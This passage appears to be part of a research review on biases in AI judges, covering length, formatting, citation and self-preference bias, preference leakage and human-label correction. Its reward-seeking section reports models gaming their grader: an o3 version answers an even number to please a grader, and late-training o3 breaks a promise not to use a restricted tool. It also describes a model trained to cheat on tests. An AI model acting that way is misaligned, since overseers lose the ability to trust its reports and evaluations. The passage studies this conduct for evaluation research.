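Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to make an answer longer without making it better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and added the rephrased copy to the original answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

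Soumik tested whether judges favour longer answers, using 50 pairs in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o was almost neutral, at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer, at −0.12.

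As a check, he cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs, so they could recognize when extra length was useful.

Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias is now small, because the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. I would put less weight on this figure than they do.

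The correlation comes from ordinary MT-Bench pairs, where length, content and quality all vary together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.003 on these pairs but a bias of +0.40 on Soumik's controlled pairs.

Whether a judge favors a longer answer also depends on the kind of text added. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, built answers from true and false statements, with or without elaboration that added no content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in every pair of equal quality, but it penalized obvious filler. Across fifteen judges, the estimated preference for elaboration was strong in small or cheap models and close to zero in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus result comes from a single set of 30 answers.

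Some wrong verdicts come from a judge's lack of knowledge rather than bias. To separate the two, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of answers that the judge had already ranked correctly. They rewrote the answers so that a judge biased by length would prefer the worse one, then counted how many verdicts flipped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped on 11% of the pairs, and Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge, flipped on 74%. The judges date from 2025 or earlier. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers discarded rewritten pairs when Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict no longer matched the human one, which could have removed some of the most misleading pairs.

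### Formatting and citations

Style had the largest effect in Soumik's study. He gave judges the same content twice, once in plain prose and once in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. The bias towards markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown might be easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every AI judge except GPT-4o. Two annotators are very few, but the gap is large.

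Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked a different question, which is whether style can make a judge choose a wrong answer. They tested three newer judges on 500 pairs for each bias:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Right answer chosen in the length test | 94% | 95% | 76% |
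| Right answer chosen when the wrong one has better formatting | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Right answer chosen when the wrong one has invented citations | 79% | 71% | 51% |

Formatting rarely made a wrong answer win. Together with Soumik's result, this suggests that formatting mainly breaks ties, which still matters a good deal when two chatbots are close in quality.

Invented citations misled the judges much more, and Gemma did no better than chance. Lack of knowledge probably isn't the reason, because all three judges chose the right answer at least 92% of the time when Yin and colleagues used the same question set to test confident wording.

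Genuine-looking sources also sway AI judges when both answers are sound. Zhao and colleagues added source labels and similar markers to one of two otherwise equivalent answers. On HotpotQA questions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, although it could have correctly declared a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 50.9% of the time.

A warning in the prompt helps. In Yin and colleagues' citation test, it raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 from 79% to 91% and Gemma from 51% to 75%. Zhao and colleagues also wrote pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. Stronger instructions to ignore citations stopped judges from choosing the worse answer, but also made them call ties on pairs with a real difference. Judges did better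 when they first rewrote both answers without the citation display, keeping the reasoning, and then compared them. With this method, they picked the better answer at least 96.5% of the time.

### AlpacaEval's length correction

AlpacaEval leaves the prompt alone and relies on the regression from Dubois and colleagues. In simplified notation, the chance that the judge prefers model m's answer to prompt x over the baseline's is

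σ( a_m + b_m · f(length difference) + d_m,x )

Here a_m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, b_m is the effect of length, and d_m,x adjusts for how hard the prompt is for that model. The function f is zero when the two answers are equally long. The corrected win rate is the average of σ(a_m + d_m,x) over all prompts.

For example, a prompt of average difficulty has d_m,x = 0. If a_m is 0.2 and the extra length contributes 0.6, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.8), or 69%. Without the length term, it is σ(0.2), or 55%.

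The main evidence for the correction is that it brings AlpacaEval's ranking closer to human votes. It raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training.

The estimate of b_m depends on having both short and long answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this range of lengths. If a model always writes much longer answers than the baseline, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how the model would do at equal length.

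### When longer answers really are better

A more basic objection is that length is sometimes a sign of quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that length affects verdicts through the amount of information in an answer. The user presumably wanted some of that information, and a correction that removes the whole effect of length also removes credit for it.

Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't settle how much to remove when the task is to rank individual answers. Suppose the judge's verdict depends on

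(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

If δ times its length is added to each answer's quality, and c, the weight the judge gives to length, is reduced by δ, every predicted verdict stays the same. A judge biased towards length and an unbiased judge comparing answers whose quality rises with length can therefore produce identical data. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c. A program will still return an estimate of c, but the estimate comes from the assumption that length and quality are unrelated.

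AlpacaEval is in a somewhat better position. It can estimate b_m because each model has one general quality term and many answers of different lengths. The estimate still assumes that, after accounting for prompt difficulty, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

How the correction works out in practice depends on the data:

| Data | Source of the key | Before correction | After correction |
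|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs | People | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | People | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval, summaries | People | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar, chatbot answers | GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The LLMBar figures measure agreement with the key, while the SummEval and Nectar figures measure the share of the best answers that the method found. The LLMBar correction also covered formatting and was fitted using the human labels. LLMBar's "Neighbor" pairs are designed to make the worse answer look attractive, so removing the effect of length helps a lot. In SummEval, longer summaries tended to get higher human scores, and the correction made the ranking worse, though that test covered only 20 articles. Nectar is weaker evidence for the objection because its key is GPT-4's own ranking, which may have the same bias toward length.

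Xu and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions, which measures the length preference directly. The other is to collect a few trusted labels and use the correction only if it improves agreement with them. This check was tested in 6,000 trials for each number of labels, and with at least 10 labels it never applied the correction where it would have done harm. But even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

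### Tests for judges

Researchers also compare judges on benchmarks made for the purpose. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, so its key doesn't depend on anybody's taste and random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench 2 has one preferred and three rejected answers to each prompt, and guessing scores 25%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran several judges on both:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
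|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 61.1% |
| A rule that looks only at length | 22.3% | 46.7% |

The last row is reassuring, because it means that a judge can't do well on either benchmark by following length alone.

For larger models the evidence is patchier. GPT-6 scored 75% on 100 RewardBench 2 prompts in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), with a 95% interval from 66% to 83%. This was not the official evaluation, so it doesn't establish that a small reward model is the better judge. Excluding ties, Norman and colleagues measured about 96% on JudgeBench for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best judges.

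Scores on human preferences remain much lower. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested five recent judges, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a range of preference datasets. The judges scored 63% to 73% on MT-Human and 58% to 61% on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. Reweighting the judges raised their MT-Human scores to between 80% and 81%, so at least part of the disagreement seems to be about which qualities matter most.

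## What goes wrong when the judge is related to the model it grades?

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers by more than their quality warrants. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answer often deserves to win. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 ranked eight models' answers to medical questions without being told which model wrote each one. It placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. But the other seven judges ranked those same answers about second out of eight on average, so most of that win rate reflects good answers.

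Four studies from 2026 try to separate bias from quality in different ways. Their results range from a preference in every judge to no preference on average.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

A fair judge would not consistently choose its own answer over an equally good one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

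Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge made it both times. The bias is a difference between two rates:

bias = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing a designated answer when neither is its own)

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three had a bias close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

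Some of these figures mean little, because seven of the 20 models failed a basic test of judging ability. To pass, a model had to choose the better answer in 80% of pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 55%, and in the equal pairs it chose its own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time. Of the 13 models that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

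The main weakness of the design is that it relies on two proprietary judges to determine which answers are equal. GPT-5-Chat's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. Three human experts also sorted answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs, a fairly good result given that the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs. Still, if both judges underrate something that LongCat does well, LongCat's correct choices will look like bias.

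The baseline corrects for how consistently a judge chooses when the order of the answers changes. Yang and colleagues argue that it also removes general preferences for style, but it probably doesn't remove all of them. A judge that favors bullet points and also writes with them would choose its own answers more often than the baseline predicts.

### Comparing wrong answers with other wrong answers

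Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned how earlier studies measured self-preference. Those studies often used questions that the judge had answered wrongly, where a vote for its own answer is clearly a mistake. But a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution, so it might vote for its own wrong answer because it is guessing.

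To test this, the researchers kept the question and the better answer fixed, and replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The self-preference is the difference:

P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's wrong answer)

On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B showed a large self-preference bias. It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

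Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies totaling 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

This is strong evidence that the older measurements were too high, but weaker evidence that self-preference is rare, because some judges still have much more of it than the average suggests. On a set of 500 maths problems, the average reduction was 98.8%, but Qwen2.5-72B still had 20 points of self-preference, though on only 20 questions. The bias also remained more often in larger models and on open-ended tasks. For those tasks, three AI judges chose the "better" answer by majority vote, so the control still depends on other models.

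Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased self-preference in Qwen models, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes made the bias slightly worse. They had more success when the judge picked separate winners for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict. This cut the bias of four strongly self-favouring models by 31.5% on average.

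### Taking the writing away

A model's answers have a recognizable style, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge favors the author or the writing. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by giving judges no model-written text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as an event or a character. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

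A simple classifier still correctly identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers fitted a statistical model that accounts for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are, leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

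That effect is an average across judges, and it varied widely when the researchers let it differ from judge to judge. Some judges may therefore favour themselves while others do the reverse, which would fit the mixed results from Yang and colleagues.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the judges a source for each selection, sometimes a false one. Selections labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than the same selections labeled "another language model". The true source made no measurable difference. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered scores for those attributed to others.

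The effect was smaller on research proposals, about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for the overall score, and the label slightly lowered feasibility scores. The effect matters in practice wherever software tells a model that it is reviewing its own draft.

### Asking other judges about the same answer

Ansari and colleagues kept the full text and changed the judge instead. They used 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked, and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model answered every question, and each then scored and ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The main measure is

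(average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers averaged between first and second place in its own rankings and between fourth and fifth in the other judges' rankings.

The researchers also calculated two other measures, which can give a very different impression:

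| Judge | Places higher than other judges put its answer | Score compared with other judges' (0–5 scale) | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than other judges ranked them, even though it gave those answers lower scores than the other judges did. It scored every model strictly, so raw scores alone would have hidden the bias. The Qwen models also favored their own answers, but those answers were the weakest and rarely won even in the Qwen models' own rankings, so a win rate alone would have missed the bias.

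Removing the scoring criteria left the bias at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Naming the author of each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, so hiding names doesn't prevent it.

The measure has an important limitation because the other seven judges aren't necessarily right. A model that values thorough answers will both write them and rank them highly, even if it doesn't know which answers are its own. Deciding whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrates its answers or the other judges underrate them takes medical judgment, and the physicians' review was incomplete when the study appeared.

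### Why the four studies disagree

| Study | What judges compare | What stands in for true quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Their own answer and an equal one | Scores from two proprietary judges | 8 of 20 favour themselves, 9 favour others |
| Roytburg and colleagues | A wrong answer, their own or another model's, with a better one | Answer keys, or three AI judges | About a tenth of the earlier effect remains |
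| Chae and colleagues | Selections of story elements | A statistical estimate from all the judges' scores | None on average without labels |
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight answers to a medical question | The other seven judges | All 8 favour themselves |

The last two rows conflict most sharply, and the presence of prose probably explains much of the difference. Judges showed no average preference for their own choices when there was no prose to read, but a clear preference when there was. Wataoka and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that judges favour familiar text, meaning text they would have been likely to write themselves. That fits the medical results well, but Chae and colleagues point out that it fits theirs less well, because each model's selections should also have been familiar to it.

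The results on labels also conflict. Telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the score, while showing it the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. One possible reason is that a model doesn't always recognize its own product name, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" may influence its judgment less than "your own selection". The tasks also differed. Chae and colleagues asked the judge to score one item at a time, while Ansari and colleagues asked it to rank eight.

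Ansari and colleagues would also treat some of what Roytburg and colleagues remove as self-preference. If a judge can't tell which medical answer is correct and falls back on style, answers in its own style have an advantage. Roytburg and colleagues subtract the support that another model's wrong answer would have received, but Ansari and colleagues don't make this correction when they compare the judge with outside judges. The models also differ. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested small or older ones, and their results suggest that larger models keep more of the bias.

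The size of self-preference is therefore uncertain, and it varies too much between judges for a single correction to work. The cause matters less to someone comparing chatbots, because a ranking that moves a model up three places when that model is the judge is unfair whether the model recognizes its own answers or just prefers their style.

### Preference leakage

Leaving a judge's own answers out of a comparison doesn't solve the problem if one of the other models learned from that judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Preference Leakage* and distinguished three ways the model that produced the training data can be related to the judge. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, through further training or training on its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

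The researchers took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then trained three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without chat training, because that training might already have included another model's outputs. They compared the trained models in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. The judges were the same three models that had written the training answers.

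For two students, i and j, let WR(i, j) be the win rate of student i when student j's teacher is the judge. The average win rate of student i under the two judges is

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

The preference leakage score measures how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds that average, as a proportion of it. It then takes the mean for the two students:

score = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

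The two Mistral students trained by GPT-4o and Gemini had these win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The GPT-4o student's win rate is 55.1% under GPT-4o and 36.8% under Gemini, for an average of 45.95%. Its win rate under GPT-4o is 9.15 points above that average, or 19.9% higher. The Gemini student averages 54.05%, and its win rate under Gemini is also 9.15 points above its average, or 16.9% higher. The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% is 18.4%.

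When the students are about equally good, as they are here, the score is close to how many points a student's win rate changes when the judge changes. The win rate of GPT-4o's student drops 18.3 points when Gemini replaces GPT-4o as the judge. Each judge also rates the student trained on its own answers as the better one.

The score can't show which judge is more biased, since either one could cause the whole difference. So three people also compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the human choices, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

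### When leakage is large and when it is small

The choice of teachers made a very large difference:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

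GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage. The score only measures differences between the two judges, so it would be near zero if neither favoured its own student, but also if both had the same tastes and overrated both students equally. The test therefore can't detect errors that judges from different companies share.

Leakage was weaker when the teacher and the judge were less closely related. These scores are averages over the two benchmarks for Mistral students, and the researchers made the same changes on the Gemini side:

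| Relationship | Example | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o writes the training answers and judges | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | A student of GPT-4o writes the answers, GPT-4o judges | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| Same family, close versions | GPT-4o writes the answers, GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions | GPT-4o writes the answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

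The inheritance result is the most worrying for anyone trying to track training data. The new student was trained only on text from a model that had itself been trained on GPT-4o's output, yet the advantage it got from the judge was nearly as large. Developers often train on public datasets without knowing which model wrote each answer, so they may be unable to tell which judges are related to their model.

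Mixing in other data reduces leakage only by lowering the teacher's share. The researchers replaced some of the teacher's answers with human writing or with answers from many models, keeping the total at 30,000. Leakage rose with the teacher's share, and they found no level below which it disappeared.

Most of these experiments trained the student to imitate the teacher's full answers. The bias was much smaller when the teacher only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices through DPO, with the average score falling from 23.6% to 5.2%. This is mildly reassuring about Zephyr, for which GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the grades. But the result comes from a single pair of Mistral students, and a shift of about five points is still enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

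The judges' bias toward their own students doesn't seem to come from recognizing them. When asked directly whether an answer came from their own student, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small text classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers do contain detectable signs of which teacher the student learned from.

Some of that trace is style. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% with the style removed and to 9.8% with the formatting removed. For Llama and Gemini students, it fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. This test used Gemini 2.0 as the judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

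Leakage also depends on the subject. It was lowest for maths questions, which have a definite answer, and higher for writing and programming.

Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. Three versions of Vicuna, a chatbot trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, than on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. A difference in this direction would be expected from leakage, but three related models are too few to rule out other explanations, such as a preference for long answers.

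To compare remedies, Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without any remedy, 18.3 with a warning to be impartial, and 18.7 with paraphrasing. The only method that helped a lot estimated the bias on similar held-out examples and then adjusted the verdicts, which reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

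### Judges that learn from other judges

Many open-weight judges were trained on GPT-4's verdicts, so they may not be independent of GPT-4 even though their users run them themselves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this training also makes the judges favour GPT-4's answers.

The researchers trained two copies of Mistral 7B as judges on the same questions and answers. One learned from GPT-4's verdicts and explanations, the other from GPT-3.5's. They then tested both judges on pairs from a dataset called OffsetBias, in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer with deliberate flaws, such as going off topic or including errors. A judge biased toward GPT-4's writing should do badly on these pairs.

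Both judges did badly, because the wrong answers are designed to look good. The judge taught by GPT-3.5 was right on 26.9% of pairs, and the judge taught by GPT-4 on only 18.2%. The same Mistral model scored 32.2% before any training as a judge. On ordinary comparisons in MT-Bench, the GPT-4-taught judge scored slightly higher than the other, 70.0% against 69.5%, so anyone choosing between them by a standard accuracy test would have picked the more biased judge.

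GPT-4's explanations contributed to the problem as well as its verdicts. In another run, the researchers kept only the examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, so the two judges they trained differed only in the explanations they learned from. The judge taught by GPT-4 still scored worse on OffsetBias, at 18.0% against 23.0%. In its explanations, GPT-4 often praised features typical of its own answers, such as depth and extensive citation, and the new judge seems to have learned to favor them too.

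Their remedy adds a cheaper assistant model, either GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B, and has three steps:

1. Train a small scoring model on the examples where GPT-4 and the assistant agree. Use it to discard examples in which the preferred answer isn't clearly better.
2. Have the assistant list the serious flaws in both answers, then rewrite GPT-4's explanation to take them into account.
3. Train the judge on the corrected examples.

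With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 39.1% on OffsetBias and slightly, to 71.5%, on MT-Bench. Cleaning only the labels gave 27.4% on OffsetBias, and rewriting only the explanations gave 33.5%, so the explanations seem to have mattered more for this bias.

The improvement is substantial, but the corrected judge still chose the wrong answer in about three out of five of these pairs. The result also depended on how strictly the first step discarded examples. A looser threshold gave 27.7% and a stricter one 23.9%. GPT-4 was the only main teacher in the study, so other teachers might pass on more or less of this bias.

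### Training on whatever the judge likes

Reinforcement learning creates a stronger pressure than grading finished answers or training a student to copy them, because the model keeps writing new answers and learning from the judge's scores. If a judge scores eight answers and training reinforces the best-scoring one, that answer will tend to be one the judge has overrated. A consistent error pushes the model in the same direction at every step. For instance, a judge that accepts invented citations will reward a model for inventing them.

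The danger is not just theoretical, since even uninformative replies have won high scores on benchmarks with AI judges.

Besides learning one judge's weaknesses, a model could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader scores highly and producing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It uses "grader" for anything that scores a model's behaviour, including a reward model, an evaluation or a monitoring system.

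In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, and a model can pursue a grader's approval without mentioning it. The model may also recognize a stated preference as a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles and textbooks that described the grader's preferences as fact.

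They trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wants a certain behaviour and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it) − (rate when the grader wants the opposite)

The second copy is needed because reading many documents about a behaviour could make a model do it more often regardless of who wants it, or lead the model to assume that the user wants it too. The researchers set the grader against another authority so they could see which one the model followed.

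The first experiments used harmless differences in coding style, such as the choice between two ways of writing a loop. The models tested were versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less, so a general increase in obedience is an unlikely explanation.

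A test of honesty had more serious results. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
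|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any invented documents, so believing that the grader wanted results didn't make it less honest, whereas believing that the grader wanted honesty made it much more honest. This is still a problem for evaluation, because the good behaviour appeared when the model thought a grader would reward it.

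The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

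These results may not carry over to chatbots and AI judges. The versions of o3 in the study had no safety training, unlike the models OpenAI releases. The graders in the invented documents also mostly reward a finished task or a coding style, while a judge of chatbot answers has vaguer standards that may be harder to anticipate. The study shows that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader more closely, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when the grader is a judge like GPT-4.1.

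Reward-seeking would also be harder to detect than preference leakage. A student that has copied GPT-4o's style loses its advantage when an unrelated judge grades it, which is how Li and colleagues measured preference leakage. But a reward-seeking model could work out what the new judge rewards and adapt to it. Højmark and colleagues argue that further training may not remove the tendency, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one can act identically while being graded.

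## How many human labels can an AI judge save?

Most remedies for judge bias target one known fault at a time, such as a preference for long answers or for a related model's style, so they can miss faults that nobody has thought to test for. A more general remedy is to have people label a random sample of the answers, measure the judge's total error on that sample, and correct its scores by that amount.

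Using human labels to correct an AI judge's bias works, but it saves fewer human labels than the low price of AI labels might suggest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, the best unbiased correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### Measuring the judge's error and subtracting it

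The standard method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. To estimate the share of a model's answers that people would accept, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect the model's answers to a large set of prompts, and have the judge mark each one good (1) or bad (0).
2. Pick some of the answers at random and have people mark those too.
3. On the answers that both have marked, find the average of the human mark minus the judge's mark.
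4. Add that difference to the judge's average on the rest. If the judge is too generous, the difference is negative and the score goes down.

Suppose people would accept 80% of a model's answers, so its true score is 0.80. The judge is right about 85% of the good answers and 60% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, these are the expected counts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
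| People pass | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| People fail | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 800 of the 1,000 answers. It passes 76% of them, which understates the score by 4 points. More verdicts from the same judge would make the 76% more precise but wouldn't remove this error. With human marks on 1,000 answers, the researcher can measure the gap and add it to the judge's score.

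In symbols, h is the human mark and j is the judge's mark. There are n answers with both marks and N answers with only the judge's:

estimate = (average of j over the N answers) + (average of h − j over the n answers)

variance = Var(j)/N + Var(h − j)/n

The first part of the variance shrinks as the judge marks more answers, which is cheap. The second part depends on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer and shrinks only with more human labels.

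In the example, this second part is large because the judge wrongly fails 120 answers and wrongly passes 80. The variance of its error, Var(h − j), is 0.198, while the variance of the human marks alone is 0.16. With plain PPI, the 1,000 human labels would therefore give an estimate only as precise as one from about 806 human labels alone, so the researcher would do better to ignore the judge.

A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates:

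tuned estimate = λ × (PPI estimate) + (1 − λ) × (average human mark)

The best λ is Cov(h, j) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(j)], which is at most about 0.39 here. In theory, the method can't do worse with this λ than human labels alone, but in practice the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample.

The correction also depends on how researchers collect the labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. People must label a random sample, because a sample of easy cases would make the judge look too accurate. Researchers who adjust the judge's prompt should use a separate set of labels to do so, because a judge tuned on the correction sample will make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere.

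### Why a high agreement rate isn't enough

It would be convenient to skip the correction whenever a judge agrees with people often enough. But the agreement rate adds up both kinds of mistake, while the bias is the difference between them:

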